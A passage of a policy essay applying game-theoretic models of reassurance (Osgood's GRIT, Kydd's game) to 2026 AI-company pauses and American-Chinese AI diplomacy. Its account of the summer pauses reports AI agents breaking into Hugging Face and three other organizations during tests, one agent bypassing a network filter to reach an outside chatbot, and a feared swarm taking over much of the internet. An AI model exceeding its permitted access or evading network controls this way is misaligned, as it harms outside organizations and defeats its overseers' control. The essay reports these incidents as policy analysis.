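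A can also look for steps that would mainly hurt an aggressor. If a trustworthy A lost *x* instead of 2*x* by taking the step, and an untrustworthy one still lost 4*x*, a trustworthy A could convince B by losing about 2 instead of 4. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, give examples from earlier research, such as passing up easy chances to expand and investing mainly in defensive technology. Gorbachev's withdrawal of tanks from Eastern Europe was a step of this kind, because NATO's main fear about those tanks was that they could be used in a surprise attack.

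Sometimes an announcement alone is credible. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* considers what happens when businesses make expensive preparations because they expect two governments to cooperate. A leader who plans to cheat may not want to mislead those businesses, which makes a promise of cooperation easier to believe. The effect is weaker when markets work badly. It would presumably also be weaker for a test halt, which few businesses need to prepare for, than for a trade agreement.

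### Kydd's reassurance game

In the bomber example only B has doubts, but the political scientist Andrew Kydd studied rivals who doubt each other. His article *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), which cites Osgood, Etzioni and Lindskold, found that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He developed the argument further in a 2005 book on trust between states.

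Kydd's game has two rounds. In each, both governments choose at the same time whether to hold back or arm. A trustworthy government has the preferences of the assurance game, and an untrustworthy one has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each government knows its own preferences but not its rival's, and Kydd defines trust as the probability a government assigns to its rival being trustworthy. The first round's payoffs are the second round's multiplied by a number α, so a small α means a small first step.

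Yoder and Haynes explain the game with simple payoffs, which can be used to work out the right size for the first step. Let *t* be each side's trust in the other. An untrustworthy government that pretends to be friendly in the first round loses α, whether its rival holds back or arms. In return, it has a chance *t* of gaining 2 points in the second round by exploiting a trustworthy rival. Pretending is therefore not worthwhile if α is greater than 2*t*.

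A trustworthy government also loses α if it holds back and its rival arms. But if both hold back it gains α, because it prefers mutual restraint to exploiting the other side. On average, holding back costs it α(1 − 2*t*), and the second-round cooperation that may follow is worth 2*t*. If trust is below 50 per cent, the first round therefore separates the two kinds of government when:

2*t* < α < 2*t* ÷ (1 − 2*t*)

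| Trust at the start | Smallest first round that separates them | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |

This result partly supports Osgood, because the first step should be smaller when the two sides trust each other less. The step also resembles his initiatives more than the scrapped bombers did. It carries a risk, but neither side loses anything by it if both turn out to be trustworthy.

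Kydd concluded that governments that want only security can find a way to reassure each other "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". He was answering offensive realists, who hold that states can never be confident about each other's intentions and must prepare for the worst. They object that a conciliatory step is nearly always either too dangerous for a peaceful state to take or too small to deter a hostile state from taking it too. Kydd replied that there must be some size in between.

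In this version of the game, some first steps do separate the two kinds of government, but the right size may be hard to find. At 10 per cent trust, the first round must be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second, so a government would have to estimate its rival's distrust quite accurately. The range also depends on the payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma given earlier, exploiting a rival is worth 3 points more than mutual arming, compared with 2 here. That raises the smallest useful first round to 3*t*, and no first step separates the two kinds of government if trust is below one in six.

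A first step of the wrong size can fail in three ways. If trust is fairly high and the first step is small, both trustworthy and untrustworthy governments refrain from arming at first, but the untrustworthy ones arm once the stakes rise. Osgood's critics worried about this kind of patient exploiter. If trust is low and the first step is large, even trustworthy governments arm in both rounds. If trust is low and the first step is small, untrustworthy governments sometimes pretend to be trustworthy, so a friendly response is only weak evidence of trustworthiness.

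Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people, almost all of them students. As Kydd's theory predicts, trustworthy pairs were most likely to end up cooperating after a first round with medium stakes. But initial distrust reduced cooperation more than he expected. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with medium stakes. The players knew the odds and payoffs, which governments don't, so reassurance is probably harder between real rivals.

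Kydd's main historical example was Gorbachev, who he argued won American trust through costly steps, such as leaving Afghanistan and withdrawing forces from Eastern Europe. The West responded more strongly to the 1988 troop cuts than to the earlier test halt, which fits his argument but doesn't rule out the other explanations, including the disarmament treaty the two governments had signed in between.

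### Whether small steps add up

Osgood could reply that a series of small steps may convince a rival even if none of them would do so alone. The bomber example gives this some support. Suppose A divides a step of 2.5 into five steps of 0.5, and B withholds its trust until A has taken all five. A loses 5 over the series if it is trustworthy and 10 if it is not, so an untrustworthy A is better off not starting. The losses have to add up, however, so ten steps would not convince B if A lost nothing by taking them.

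B may also find it hard to wait. If no untrustworthy A would begin the series, B can be sure of A after the first step and has little reason to insist on the other four. But an untrustworthy A that expects B to give in early will take one step, losing 2, to gain trust worth 8. The series is therefore convincing only if B can be relied on to withhold its trust until all five steps are complete.

Osgood wanted rivals to reciprocate early, but this has its own drawback. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) shows that when a government reliably rewards cooperation, hostile states have more reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less. In the bomber example, suppose B immediately rewards any step with a concession worth 4 to A. An untrustworthy A will now take steps of up to 3 instead of 2, so B needs a larger step to learn anything. B might accept learning less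 in exchange for more cooperation, since nuclear tests stop even if the rival stops them for selfish reasons.

The economist Joel Watson studied a similar problem in business partnerships. In his model in *Starting small and renegotiation* (1999), two partners set the stakes together, and each decides whether to cooperate or betray the other. They start with small stakes and raise them as they learn about each other, and the stakes rise faster when both have doubts than when only one does. In a related paper, *Starting Small and Commitment*, Watson showed that in the most efficient outcomes, good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first.

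These results are encouraging for GRIT, but they depend on how fast the stakes grow. If the stakes jump, an untrustworthy partner can behave well until the jump and then betray the other side. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson give the same warning in *Starting Small* for a Prisoner's Dilemma played twice. They recommend a second round with larger stakes than the first, "but not too much larger". In Kydd's game with 25 per cent trust, the second round can be at most twice as important as the first.

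The first round must also give the rival something to gain from betrayal. A government that publishes its earthquake records isn't starting small in this sense, because its rival has nothing to exploit. A six-month halt to atmospheric testing comes closer, since the rival could use those months to get ahead. A government also gives up more the longer it halts testing, so it can enlarge the step by continuing the halt.

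Intentions usually vary by degree. Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, model a principal who sets the size of a project in each period and an agent who then cooperates or betrays. Only the agent knows how much it would gain from betrayal, and that gain can take many values, so cooperation on a project of one size rules out only the agents that would have betrayed the principal at that size. Wheeler made much the same objection to GRIT.

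Small steps can also help without proving anyone's intentions. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, a forum post, gives the example of two people who each need to put a million dollars into a joint project. If they put in $10 at a time, either can walk off with only $10 and would give up a far larger gain later. Even so, according to the post, people sometimes run away with the first half of a payment.

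Arms cuts don't divide as neatly as payments. A government that breaks its word after ten rounds of cuts faces a rival weakened by all ten, whereas a cheat who takes one $10 payment gains no more in the tenth round than in the first. The temptation to cheat can therefore grow even when the steps are equal, especially if the other side has been cheating all along. This is a good reason to keep a deterrent throughout, as Osgood insisted.

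### Two tit-for-tat players in a deadlock

Two governments that follow tit-for-tat can also get stuck in mutual arming even if neither has hostile intentions. The table uses the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs given earlier to show what happens when one government, A, breaks the pattern once or twice and then returns to tit-for-tat. Each pair gives A's points, then B's.

| Round | If A holds back once | Points | If A holds back twice | Points |
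| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | B arms | 0, 4 | B arms | 0, 4 |
| 2 | A arms, B holds back | 4, 0 | Both hold back | 3, 3 |
| 3 | A holds back, B arms | 0, 4 | Both hold back | 3, 3 |
| 4 | A arms, B holds back | 4, 0 | Both hold back | 3, 3 |
| Total | | 8, 8 | | 9, 13 |

A single cooperative move only starts an alternation in which the two sides take turns exploiting each other. A second restores cooperation because it coincides with B's first. In the assurance game, where exploiting a rival earns 2 points instead of 4, the alternation averages 1 point a round, which is no better than the deadlock. A government that gives up after one step therefore gains nothing.

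B gains more than A when A goes first, so each government would like the other to move first. While both wait, each loses 2 points a round compared with mutual restraint. They can avoid this if both show restraint in the same round, because tit-for-tat then restores cooperation immediately and neither side is exposed. The American and Soviet governments did something like this on 20 April 1964, when they simultaneously announced cuts in fissile-material production.

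### Misread moves and the limits of persistence

Tit-for-tat also works badly when governments misread each other. Suppose two tit-for-tat players start by cooperating, but each occasionally mistakes a friendly move for a hostile one or, equally often, a hostile move for a friendly one. One mistake makes them take turns retaliating, and another can lead both to arm. In the long run, both cooperate in a quarter of rounds, and they average 2 points instead of 3, even if mistakes are rare.

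Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, call this problem misperception and distinguish it from mistrust, their term for uncertainty about a rival's preferences or capabilities. They find that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, but private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. For example, if only A notices a false alarm and retaliates, B sees an unprovoked attack. If B also knows about the alarm, it can at least understand A's reaction.

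Osgood's rule about announcing steps helps here, because B can check a public announcement against what its instruments detect. A can also overlook some doubtful hostile acts, as Kennedy did with the suspicious signals of June 1963, but not too many. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, B gets 3 points a round by cooperating. If B always arms and A overlooks a share *f* of those acts, B averages 4*f* + (1 − *f*), or 1 + 3*f*, points a round, so arming becomes the better choice once A overlooks more than two-thirds of them.

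When B doesn't answer a conciliatory step, A has to decide whether to take another. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is willing to reciprocate, and expects that even a willing B would leave half of A's steps unanswered because it misreads them or reacts slowly. Each step lowers A's payoff by 1 point, and restored cooperation would raise it by 20.

| Unanswered steps so far | Chance that B is willing | Expected benefit of another step |
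| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 33% | 3.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 4 | 6% | 0.6 |

A should continue after three unanswered steps but stop after a fourth. If a willing B would fail to answer only one step in five, A should stop after two, because silence would then be much stronger evidence that B is unwilling. Goldstein and Freeman found a good deal of inertia in American and Soviet policy, which favours the longer series. What A gives up with each step matters as much. If it were 4 points instead of 1, A should stop after the first unanswered step.

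A's persistence invites exploitation when B prefers exploiting A to cooperating and expects A to continue whatever B does. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, B gets 4 points by arming while A holds back and 3 by reciprocating, so it gains 1 point for every round it delays. B has a reason to reciprocate only if A might stop. If B would then lose cooperation worth 20 points, it does better to reciprocate when the chance that A will stop is above 5 per cent.

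A should therefore avoid promising unlimited patience, and Osgood's rule on surprise keeps B from knowing when A's patience will end. Gorbachev gave up some of that uncertainty in 1986 when he extended his halt to nuclear testing after the United States had tested. The danger is smaller in an assurance game, where B would rather reciprocate than exploit A. Patience then gives B time to understand A's steps without tempting it to wait.

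### Fixed intentions, known payoffs and visible moves

In Kydd's game, a government that is trustworthy in the first round is still trustworthy in the second, but real governments change. Within seventeen months of Kennedy's speech at American University, he was dead and Khrushchev had lost office, which made much of what they had learned about each other obsolete. A government's intentions can also change as it grows stronger and exploiting the other side becomes easier. Yoder and Haynes cite later models in which reassurance is still possible, though harder, while power is shifting.

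The models also assume that each side knows how much a trustworthy government and an untrustworthy one would each lose by taking a step. In the bomber example, suppose B suspects that an untrustworthy A would lose only 2.5*x* instead of 4*x*. It would then take steps of up to 3.2, while a trustworthy A would stop at 3, so no step could convince B. American officials discounted Khrushchev's troop cuts for a similar reason, because they thought that soldiers mattered little in the nuclear age. Kennedy's test halt had the same weakness for its first year, when the United States had no atmospheric series ready.

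In Kydd's game, each government sees exactly what the other did in the first round. If an untrustworthy A could secretly fake a step by giving up only a quarter of what the real step would require, it would be willing to fake one of any size up to 8, far larger than any step a trustworthy A would be willing to take. The Soviet Union faked a step in this way when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly continuing its weapons programme.

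## The AI pauses and American-Chinese exchanges of 2026

A government can detect a rival's atmospheric nuclear test from another continent, but outsiders can't easily tell whether an AI company has stopped training a model, so a pause is easy to fake. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless announced several pauses and delays, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In the same months, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, while the United States tightened its restrictions on the chips that Chinese developers use.

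### A pledge withdrawn and a summer of pauses

On 24 February 2026, a new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company had written for itself, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pause would previously have shown rivals that Anthropic was willing to stop even when doing so hurt the company, but now they could take it to mean only that Anthropic felt comfortably ahead.

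In June Anthropic offered a slowdown that would apply only if every rival joined. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of the company, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will." That is a little harsh, since a company in an assurance game could make the same offer in good faith. But the condition gets harder to meet with every additional rival. If each of five rivals had an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance of a slowdown would be only about one in three.

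The first real pauses followed accidents. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused for two weeks part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests. A month later it reported that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

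In late September OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India, relying on OpenAI's report, attributed the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

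These pauses were for repairs. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, so its rivals had no concession to reciprocate. Such a pause is also weak evidence that a company would hold back for the common good, because even a selfish company would stop a system that was attacking outsiders and exposing the company to lawsuits. Eisenhower had discounted the Soviet test halt of March 1958 for a similar reason.

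The Hugging Face attack may have mattered more for its effect on what developers wanted. A lead is worth less if the leader can't safely use it, so such an accident could make getting ahead less attractive, as the Cuban missile crisis may have done for Khrushchev.

### Amodei's essay and OpenAI's answer

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the attack. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. He said this had been speeding up progress since about the summer. He wanted pacing, a deliberate slowing of frontier AI, and said explicitly that this did not mean halting training.

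Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones, above all China. Only the first step was an initiative in Osgood's sense, because Anthropic committed itself to it immediately and alone. The other two were proposals for negotiation. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thought the second might need exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

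Disputes over inspectors had held up the test ban for years, whereas Anthropic invited inspectors in before there was any agreement for them to verify. This gave up some secrecy but did not slow the company down, so it was weak evidence of restraint. It was more useful as preparation, since it would make later promises to slow down easier to check.

The essay followed Osgood's rule of inviting an answer without demanding one less closely. Amodei asked governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment, and by Horowitz's definition that demand meant the commitment was not an initiative at all. The demand has a practical case, however, because a superpower in 1963 had one main rival to persuade, whereas Anthropic had several, and a law could bind those that preferred to take advantage of its restraint.

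Within days, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing and said that OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk, who leads the developer xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* fairly concludes that neither man had endorsed the full plan.

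Altman's promise is the clearest case of reciprocation between AI companies in 2026, because it came quickly and matched the initiative in kind. But it was only a promise, and it is hard to tell how far the initiative prompted it. Altman also said that pacing had been a main subject of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks, and after the Hugging Face attack the company had good reasons of its own to let outsiders in. The same difficulty arises with Khrushchev's response to Kennedy's speech. Reciprocation became still harder to identify on 29 September, when both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

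Anthropic did carry out its own step. In October it agreed to an assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In November METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. This gave rivals and legislators information about the company from an outside source, which no one had for the summer's training pauses.

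Osgood wanted an initiative to serve as a template for the other side, but the general call to slow down was harder for a rival to match. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) point out that the industry had no agreed measure of pacing. Pacing could mean limits on what models can do, on the computing power behind them, or on how a company divides its resources between selling current models and developing new ones. A company could copy the evaluators, but if it also announced that it would "pace the frontier", it would be unclear what it had promised.

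Critics also asked who benefits when the leading company proposes a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. His argument holds even if Amodei was sincere, because a rival would still have reason to suspect a slowdown that preserved Anthropic's lead.

Osgood's idea had more support from workers in the AI industry than it could have expected in the cold war arms industry. Horowitz had expected arms workers to resist initiatives. By September 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for the tools to pace automated AI development, and it is hard to imagine a comparable petition from the bomber plants of 1963. The signers were asking for the ability to slow down, however, which is less than agreeing to take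 a pay cut to do it.

### The delay and the waiting period of November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced further "voluntary and unilateral" steps. Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next frontier model from November to January at the earliest, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. After training any model that advanced the frontier, it would now wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, which sets it apart from the summer pauses.

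| Osgood's rule | Training pauses, July–September | Outside evaluators, September | Delay and waiting period, November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Declare a general policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Announce the step beforehand | No, or only as it began | Yes | Partly |
| Invite an answer without demanding one | No invitation | Invitation, with a call for laws | Mainly a call for laws |
| Let the rival check | Hardly | Partly, through published findings | Hardly, so far |
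| Enlarge the steps after an answer | No | First step | Larger than in September |

The November steps came closest to a graduated series. Anthropic had given up some secrecy in September, and after a partial response from OpenAI it now accepted a delay as well. But there is no sign that Altman's promise prompted these larger steps, and Amodei presented them as a demonstration of the laws he wanted. He recommended a compulsory waiting period of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted for itself.

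A rival would have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day that pretraining began. But the post also gives some evidence against its own suspicion. Anthropic had told prospective investors in a filing on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining by more than a month, and the blogger believes this because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Signalling theory likewise treats a statement as more credible when lying would be risky. The filing therefore makes the delay credible, but investors and rivals still had to take Anthropic's word for the reason.

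The filing also makes it harder to call the delay an initiative. Anthropic first disclosed the delay as a business risk and presented it as an example to the industry five weeks later, after its shares had begun trading on 19 November. It also kept selling its products and released two new models on 9 November. Its shares rose on the day of Amodei's essay, but an index provider was adding the company to its lists that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

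Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, makes the opposite criticism, that the waiting period is far too short. He compares the industry to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and thinks Amodei has offered to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. If six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from the most dangerous capabilities, as he assumes for the sake of argument, waiting 14 days for each would add up to twelve weeks, which is very little as a safety measure. Osgood would have minded the short wait less, provided that Anthropic lengthened it as others joined, and Amodei has said that it may become longer.

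Amodei has his own theory of why rivals might follow, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Rivals in this account reciprocate because they are losing recruits, rather than because they feel less threatened, as in GRIT, so the method could work even among companies that distrust one another. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company has to stay near the front to get others to follow, and that staying there also pushes the others to develop AI faster.

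Google does not seem to have slowed down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and hostile commentary, counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. The Washington Post had reported in September that Google, too, had agreed to work on restraining the pace. If both accounts are right, either the agreement was very loose or Google considered a new model every week or two consistent with it.

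### Beijing's answer to a double message

Competition for recruits was unlikely to move the Chinese government, and Amodei's September essay gave Beijing little reason to feel less threatened. In it, he asked Washington to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, and to act against the theft of models and unauthorized distillation, the use of a stronger model's answers to train a cheaper rival. Exame (2026) reports that he expected these measures, if done well, to significantly widen the American lead over the next three to five years.

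Osgood wanted the side that moved first to keep its deterrent, so he would have accepted part of Amodei's position. But Amodei was asking for a larger advantage, not just to keep the existing one. A Chinese official reading the essay saw an invitation to cooperate on safety some day and a plan to hold China back immediately. On Osgood's theory of hostile images, the plan would make the official more suspicious of the invitation.

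China's foreign ministry rejected the call for a slowdown on 14 September. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound governance of AI, the state newspaper Global Times reported, though he also spoke in favour of developing AI for everyone's good. Global Times went further in a commentary, accusing Amodei of proposing a silent cold war. In an article published the same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, complained of countries using national security as a pretext to restrict access to technology. According to The Insider's summary of The Washington Post's account, he linked the slowdown proposal directly to the American chip controls.

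Chinese researchers, speaking for themselves, raised a more specific objection. Zhang Xuanming, who works on Alibaba's Qwen models, wrote that people who already have resources can withstand a pause, but those still building a career can't. He posted this on 11 September, the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so he must have been responding to earlier talk of a slowdown. Lin Junyang, a former leader of the Qwen team, asked why Americans were telling the Chinese to slow down just as they tried to speed up. Ronny He, an engineer at the Shanghai company MiniMax, complained that the same people always set up the game and changed its rules.

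They had a point, because a general slowdown tends to preserve the existing order, and the leading side has the most to gain from choosing when it starts. Chinese companies also had their own development plans. Z.ai, a Beijing developer, announced that weekend that it had raised 33.5 billion yuan and would spend 60 per cent of it on its next model and on a system able to train itself.

Two of the experts Global Times interviewed described the distrust almost as Osgood would have. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Zhou Mi, a trade researcher, thought Americans always assume that others will do to them what they would do to others. Both were describing American motives from a distance, and state media had chosen to print their comments. But the comments mirrored the worry Amodei expressed to CBS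 that China might not slow down if the United States did.

Leicht and Singer think the refusal probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that Beijing might reconsider once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This seems plausible, because the Hugging Face attack helped change Amodei's mind in the same way. If so, China's answer would depend more on an accident in China than on anything an American company did first.

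President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the essay, saying that whoever won with AI would win everything. House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. This left Amodei in a weaker position than any of the leaders who took initiatives in the cold war. Kennedy could stop American tests, but Amodei could only delay one company's model and had no power over chip exports or his American competitors. A Chinese official who wanted to reciprocate would have had to decide whether to respond to the company or the government.

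### What the two governments did

The American and Chinese governments did reach some understandings that autumn, but through summit diplomacy rather than unilateral gestures.

| Date in 2026 | Act | How it came about | Who has confirmed it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25–26 September | AI dialogue and incident channel | Negotiated | Both governments |
| 16 November | Wider chip restrictions | Unilateral American rule | Published regulation |
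| 19 November | Human involvement in military decisions | Discussed at a summit, unwritten | American officials, with a vaguer Chinese version |

The incident channel resulted from Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Late on 25 September, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a regular dialogue on AI and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel the next day and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

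The channel, like the hot line of 1963, limits neither side, so agreeing to it is poor evidence of trust. It could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face got into a Chinese network, officials in Beijing would want to know quickly whether Washington had sent it.

The company initiatives probably did not bring about this result. Trump had rejected a slowdown less than two weeks earlier, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had worked on the channel directly with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The companies' warnings may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but the governments chose a measure that did not slow anyone down.

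On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he wanted a relationship based on "balance and reciprocity". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Less than a week later the Commerce Department issued the new chip rule. It said the National Security Council and Bessent's own department had directed it to write the rule.

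Earlier rules had restricted the export of advanced chips to Chinese companies. The new rule targeted those that rented computing power abroad instead. Suppliers would need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they knew it was providing more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China. The rule also required licences for some shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials feared chips might be diverted. Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* reports that data centres already serving such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence.

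National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the rule's expected effective date. Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that day. If Washington had been trying to follow GRIT, this timing would have been close to the worst possible, since the rule put a new burden on China in the same field where Washington was offering cooperation.

The rule's timing may have been a result of domestic pressure rather than a message. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a split within the American government over whether to issue the rule. The chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia had also already lost his job over a scandal involving Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. Chinese officials could not be sure whether the timing was a message, and Eisenhower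 had faced the same uncertainty over the Soviet tests of November 1958.

The rule formally cancelled a broader set of chip controls from the Biden administration, but China gained nothing because the government had never enforced them. The United States still permitted licensed sales of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while they tried to build their own chips.

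The least documented announcement of the year came from the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second promise is narrower than the first, because it leaves out any action that a government considers minor, while the first covers even the aim of a single drone.

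Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, China's official news agency, that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account, but it describes a proposal by Xi and doesn't mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement after the talks included the agreement. The October 1963 understanding on weapons in space was also vague at first, but a United Nations resolution soon set its wording.

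Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Monitoring would be difficult, because a satellite photograph can show a missile launcher but not whether an officer considered the order to fire. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure might come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would then still be involved, as the leaders had promised, but would decide very little.

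The understanding did not require either side to give up a capability it was known to want. Seven weeks earlier the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced a new command for autonomous warfare, and Bessent said nothing to suggest that the plan had changed. He told CNBC that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that the United States had to stay ahead in that competition. Trump was a little more forthcoming and spoke of "joint guardrails". *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him as saying that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

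As of early December, the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami, which The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026) lists AI, under the heading of innovation, as one of the three main subjects on the American agenda.

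## Whether small unilateral AI steps could be answered

Before taking a small unilateral step on AI, an American government would ask how much of its lead over China it would lose. A December 2026 estimate in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, suggests that slowing down would reduce that lead less than many people assume, because Chinese laboratories owe much of their progress to following American ones.

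### How much of the lead a slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies couldn't follow American work. The first figure rests mainly on measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Epoch found an average gap of seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14. It dates each model from its public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore estimates that the true lead is about two months longer than release dates indicate.

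The second figure is based on computing power. The Institute for Progress, a think-tank in Washington, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute also estimates that distillation shortens that lead by six and a half months. Adding that to the observed gap of seven months gives 13 and a half.

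Distillation can save a lot of work. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained it on 800,000 examples from a stronger model. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following, which it calls drafting after cyclists who save energy by riding behind the leader, is larger still. A laboratory that waits a few months can buy the same training data for much less, and can read about or steal techniques that the leader had to discover.

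Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the computing power of the last, so a company that gives up half its computing power loses much less than half its lead. Sixteen is four doublings, and if four doublings are worth 13 months, each is worth about three and a quarter:

Lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

The table applies this formula to American cuts of different sizes, assuming Chinese computing power stays the same. It shows where the lead would settle without drafting and under two assumptions about how much drafting recovers.

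| Computing power the Americans keep | Lead without drafting | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Three-quarters | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| Half | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would remove a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. The table supports this, except when a very deep cut is combined with the less favourable assumption about drafting.

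A release delay works differently, because Chinese laboratories can't distil a model they can't use. Suppose they normally stay seven months behind the public American models, but can keep within 13 and a half months of the best American models, released or not, on their own. If American companies held every model back for six months, the Chinese would be 13 months behind the best models and still seven months behind the public ones. With a delay of a year, they would be 13 and a half months behind the best models but only six weeks behind the public ones. Newspapers would then report that China had almost caught up, even though it would be further behind the best American models than with a shorter delay.

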